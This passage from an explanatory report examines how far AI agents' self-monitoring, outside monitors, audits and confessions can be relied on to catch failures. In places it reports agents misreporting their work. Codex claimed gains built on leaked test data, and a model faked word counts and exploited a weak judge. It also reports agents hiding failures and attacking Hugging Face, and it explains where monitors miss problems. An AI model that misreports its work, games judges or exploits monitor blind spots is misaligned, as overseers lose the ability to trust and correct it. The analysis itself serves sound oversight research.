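The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table applies the human review shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

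| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though they reviewed a smaller share. The number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

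He and colleagues did not measure the hours that reviewers spent. If a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 5, the total review time in the table would rise from 1,420 minutes to 2,680, while the average per pull request would fall from about 14 minutes to 9. Whether supervision has fallen therefore depends on whether one counts the time per pull request or the total, which would almost double.

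Some of the delay also moved to review. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to be merged into the product after their first human review than others by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The label was not random, so part of the difference could come from the kind of work people gave to AI.

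The available measures show no sudden decline in code quality with the reduction in human review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures miss faults that nobody has found, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain later. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its use.

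Self-monitoring does not explain why people reviewed a smaller share of the code. The company used separate review programs, which are outside monitors, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically. More capable agents helped produce the additional code, but the study does not show that they could identify which changes needed human review.

Better self-monitoring could help here. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating human attention. If agents could reliably mark the few changes most likely to be faulty, reviewers could spend their time on those and approve the rest quickly. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were not reliable enough for this, since they rated most failed patches as likely to be correct.

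## Whether a machine's report about itself can be relied on

A company that lets its machines monitor themselves still has to find out whether the monitoring works. If people check the self-monitor, they are supervising the monitor instead of the machine. If a second program checks it, somebody has to check that program too, and the chain of checks seems to have no end.

The chain of checks adds little work if each level takes much less work than the one below it. Suppose that watching a fleet of robots takes 1,000 hours a week, that checking their self-monitors takes 5% of that time, and that each further level takes 5% of the time of the level below. All the checks together then take less than 53 hours a week. But if checking the monitors takes almost as long as watching the robots, self-monitoring saves hardly any work. The objection is therefore about how much work the checks take, and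 whether quick checks can find the errors that matter.

### When one fault spoils both the work and the forecast

A self-monitor is least useful when it fails for the same reason as the machine. If a robot's camera slips, the robot may put a cup in the wrong place, then use the same camera to check its work and wrongly report that the cup is in the right place. The forest drone had a similar problem, because its vision system's uncertainty did not predict well when that system would fail.

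Different language models can also make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues compared three models' forecasts on 100 programming tasks, splitting them at 50% into predictions of success and failure. Before the work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When agents looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. In both cases, an operator who trusted a prediction because the models agreed would usually have been wrong.

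Using another company's model as the monitor does not remove the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than other models' patches, and Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Both were overconfident regardless of which model wrote the patch.

A second monitor helps most if it uses different evidence. A scale under the table can show that a robot has dropped a cup even if the camera is dirty. Suppose a robot's self-monitor and a second monitor each miss 10 of 100 failures. If their errors are unrelated, about one failure will get past both. If half of the self-monitor's misses have a cause that also makes the second monitor miss them, five or six will. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would still leave at least five undetected.

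### How many tasks people would have to audit

People can also check a sample of the tasks that the machine did not flag. In the earlier example with 10,000 tasks, the machine did 8,920 without asking for help and failed at 10 of them, a silent failure rate of about 0.1%. Auditors need a large sample to measure a rate this low, because most samples of a few hundred tasks would contain no failures.

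If each unflagged task has a 0.1% chance of having failed, the chance of finding no failures in n random audits is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits. So if 3,000 audits find no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged tasks is below 0.1%. Estimating the rate itself takes more audits. The last column assumes two minutes per audit.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Audits | Failures found on average | Hours |
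|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least one failure | 3,000 | 3 | 100 |
| Estimate the rate to within half its value | 15,400 | 15 | 510 |
| Estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value | 96,000 | 96 | 3,200 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many tasks the machines do, as long as people audit only a small part of them. To reach 3,000 audits in a month, people would have to check one in ten unflagged tasks in a fleet that does 1,000 a day, and one in a thousand in a fleet that does 100,000 a day. This answers the regress objection well for large fleets but less well for small ones, especially if their software changes often. With an update every two weeks, people would have to audit more than a fifth of the smaller fleet's unflagged tasks to reach 3,000 before the next update.

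Auditing the tasks with the lowest confidence first would find failures faster if the machine's ratings were accurate. But the machine can give high ratings to failed tasks when its monitor misses a fault, so auditors also have to check some tasks at random. They have to recognise the failures too. If they notice only half of them, the true failure rate is twice what the audits show.

Engineers can test a monitor with less work by planting failures. If the monitor misses 10% of failures, a test with 100 planted ones would usually put its estimated miss rate between about 4% and 16%. Finding 100 failures by random audits would take around 100,000 checks. But engineers can plant only failures they have thought of.

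### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

If a machine had information about itself that no outside monitor could get, its reports would be worth having even if they were sometimes wrong. Researchers call having such information "privileged access" and have tested for it mainly in language models.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, then ran the prompt to check. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models could learn only from those facts, the first should predict its own behavior no better than the second does.

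Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. After the first 10,000 examples, more examples did not much improve a model's predictions of the other.

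The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without including any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This could help supervisors, because an outside monitor trained on old records may go out of date whenever engineers update the machine.

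But the advantage held only for short answers. Models could not predict the length of a longer response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating its answer, which would explain why long answers are too hard. If so, an agent could hardly predict the result of a task with hundreds of steps this way. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

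*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than the other can without introspecting. It therefore compares models with nearly identical knowledge, on tasks such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no privileged access in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict their own and each other's behaviour.

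### Predicting one's own mistakes

For supervision, predicting whether an answer is right matters more than predicting a character in it, but the evidence for privileged access is weaker for predicting correctness.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well. These results therefore give little evidence of whether either model can identify the questions Llama would get wrong.

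Their other experiments are more useful. When the models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. An operator willing to tolerate errors in 5% of the answers could use the small outside model to accept 30% more answers without review. The small model did less well on new kinds of questions, although recalibrating it with a small sample of them helped.

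An outside model can predict another model's success partly because models often fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They also trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another as it processed the question. Across all the questions, classifiers that used another model's activity usually did about as well as those that used the model's own.

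The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activity now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for all three models, but none on mathematical questions. One plausible explanation is that each model has memorised different facts, while a difficult calculation is difficult for all of them.

This is some evidence of privileged information, but it does not favour self-reports over outside monitors in general, because the classifiers were separate programs that read the model's activity. An operator who can read a model's internal activity could use the same information without asking the model.

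### Noticing a planted thought

It is hard to verify a model's report about its internal state when nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), addressed this by putting a known pattern there. The experiments work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads about a concept, such as bread, and again while it reads neutral text.
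2. They subtract one from the other, which leaves a pattern associated with the concept.
3. They add this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation.
4. They ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Models sometimes notice and name a concept when the pattern that represents it is injected into them. An injected pattern might just make a model say yes more often, so Lindsey also injected patterns while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

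Other researchers have reproduced the effect in models with published weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection improved substantially when the researchers suppressed the activity that makes models refuse requests, so standard tests may underestimate the ability. The models used largely different parts of the network to notice that something was there and to name the concept.

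Models are less reliable at naming a concept injected into their processing than at detecting that something has changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in two models, injecting them at different depths and strengths. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), this research found that models can detect an anomaly but often guess a common word instead of the injected concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also raises the possibility that a model reacts to a disturbance in its processing without representing its own state at all. A dependable alarm would be useful to an operator either way, but if it didn't indicate what was wrong, people would still have to find the cause themselves.

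Engineers can train models to be much better at detecting concepts injected into them. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms. Yet on one test they followed the injected patterns more than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Noticing the interference did not help them resist it, so someone else would have to act on the warning. The tests also used artificial interference, and a model can make ordinary mistakes without any interference.

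### What outside monitors miss

If self-reports have no clear advantage, an operator might rely on outside monitors. Sun and colleagues tested such monitors with AgentMonBench, which includes their 100 real coding sessions, and found serious problems with them too. The benchmark measures whether monitors find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user.

In one part of AgentMonBench, the researchers planted five failures in each of 100 software projects by changing the code so that it no longer did what the documentation described. Every change passed the project's existing tests. In one example, a program that should have counted only exact matches also accepted answers with a similar meaning, which changed what its scores meant. The monitors were told that there were five changes to find. The best of the eight models scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining them, and the worst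 scored below 0.2.

The researchers also gave three monitors a mix of cases, half of which contained something the user should know. The table shows how often the monitors raised an alert when they got the evidence in linked groups.

| Monitor | Planted changes: needed alerts | Planted changes: unnecessary alerts | Real sessions: needed alerts | Real sessions: unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
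| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

On real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly every case that mattered by raising an alert almost every time. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of those cases. If only 50 of 1,000 sessions contained something the user should check, GLM-5.3 would find 27 of them and raise 152 unnecessary alerts. The user would check 179 sessions instead of 1,000 but miss 23 important choices.

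Giving these three monitors access to more evidence would not prevent most of their failures, because they usually had the relevant code but did not recognise why it mattered. Sun and colleagues found that the monitor had this code in 69% to 81% of failures in the parts that used software projects, and in every failure in the real sessions.

Combining self-monitoring with outside checks looks more promising. Sun and colleagues built a program that makes OpenAI's coding agent Codex stop and review its own work, using evidence the program supplies. In one case, adding extra training data raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 out of 120. Codex reported an improvement when it worked without the review, but with the review it found that 8 of the 80 extra examples came from the test data and rejected the result. In another case, Codex had reported that a live connection worked, but the review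 showed that the test had only read a stored response.

Codex raised the problem with the user in all five cases the researchers tried. The demonstration was small, with one run of each version per case, and the researchers chose problems of the kind the review was designed to find. It still suggests that an agent can sometimes find its own errors if another program decides when it must check for them.

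### Self-models that make a machine simpler

A self-model could help with supervision in a less obvious way, by making the machine easier for others to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews. Some networks also had to predict their own internal activity. Training minimised a combined error:

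total error = a × classification error + b × self-prediction error

The weights a and b set how much each task matters. A network can reduce its self-prediction error by predicting its activity better or by making that activity easier to predict. For example, a unit's activity is difficult to predict if it ranges from 0 to 10, but even a crude guess is close if it stays between 4 and 5.

The networks became simpler by two measures. Their final weights varied less, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used was lower. More emphasis on self-prediction usually made the effect stronger. Accuracy on the main task changed little in most cases, but the smallest digit classifiers stopped learning the task properly when training emphasized self-prediction too much.

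Premakumar and colleagues proposed that such networks would also be easier for others to predict, but did not test this. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested a related idea with networks that classify images. A network's attention determines which parts of an image influence its answer most. Some networks learned to predict their own attention. A second network then had to tell real records of the first network's attention from scrambled ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

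| Network being judged | Judge without a self-model | Judge with a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Without a self-model | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| With a self-model | 70.6% | 80.9% |

Giving the judged network a self-model helped far more than giving one to the judge. If this held for larger systems, engineers might want machines to model themselves even if people relied entirely on outside monitors.

The result may have another explanation, however. The networks with a self-model also had a component that switched off parts of their attention, and the researchers recorded the attention after this step. The resulting gaps may have made real records easier to tell from scrambled ones, whether or not predicting its own attention had changed the network. Farrell and colleagues showed that the self-model did not improve image classification in general, but this does not show which explanation is right.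 Recognising scrambled attention is also a very different task from predicting when a machine will fail.

### Getting a model to admit what it did

A machine may detect a failure and still not report it. Many of the agents given impossible tasks, for example, recognised the obstacle but did not stop and report it correctly. Training can make this worse if it rewards a claim of success more than a report of failure.

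OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive with a method called confessions. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

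In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make the letter look correct, but the first sentence, labelled 12, had only 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it would understate the share of violations that the model hid or missed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

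OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge, so its answers seemed to improve while getting worse. An equally weak judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it broke an instruction. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge. This may not hold for a more capable model, or where the judge cannot check the evidence.

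Almost all the missed violations came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore reduce dishonesty but do little about ignorance, which may well account for most of the coding agents' overconfident forecasts. A confession also comes after the work, so people can use it to decide which results to check, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and has not yet trained it at large scale.

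The method also depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If developers used confessions to find bad answers and then trained the model against those answers, the model would again be penalized for confessing and might learn to confess less. Developers would have to give up some of the most obvious uses of confessions to keep them reliable.

Self-reports were not enough when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. An operator who relies on agents to report their own misconduct needs other records, such as network traffic logs that the agents cannot change.

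### What mathematics rules out

There is also a mathematical limit on what any monitor can predict, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on what computers can decide. Suppose a predictor could always tell whether any program would succeed at its task. An engineer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, failing if the predictor predicts success and succeeding if it predicts failure. The predictor would be wrong about this program either way, so no predictor can be right about every program.

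This rules out a machine that predicts itself correctly in every case, but the same limit applies to outside monitors, so it gives no reason to prefer them. A predictor that sometimes answers "I don't know" can still be right whenever it makes a prediction, and a person can handle the remaining cases.

The limit matters even less when a task has a deadline. To find out whether a program will finish within 1,000 steps, an engineer can run a copy for 1,000 steps in a safe environment. However, the test takes as long as the task. A robot also cannot copy the world exactly, so its test may miss a hazard such as a wet floor.

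Most useful forecasts do not need certainty. Turing's result does not prevent a machine's estimates from being well calibrated, or from helping an operator see which tasks are most worth checking.
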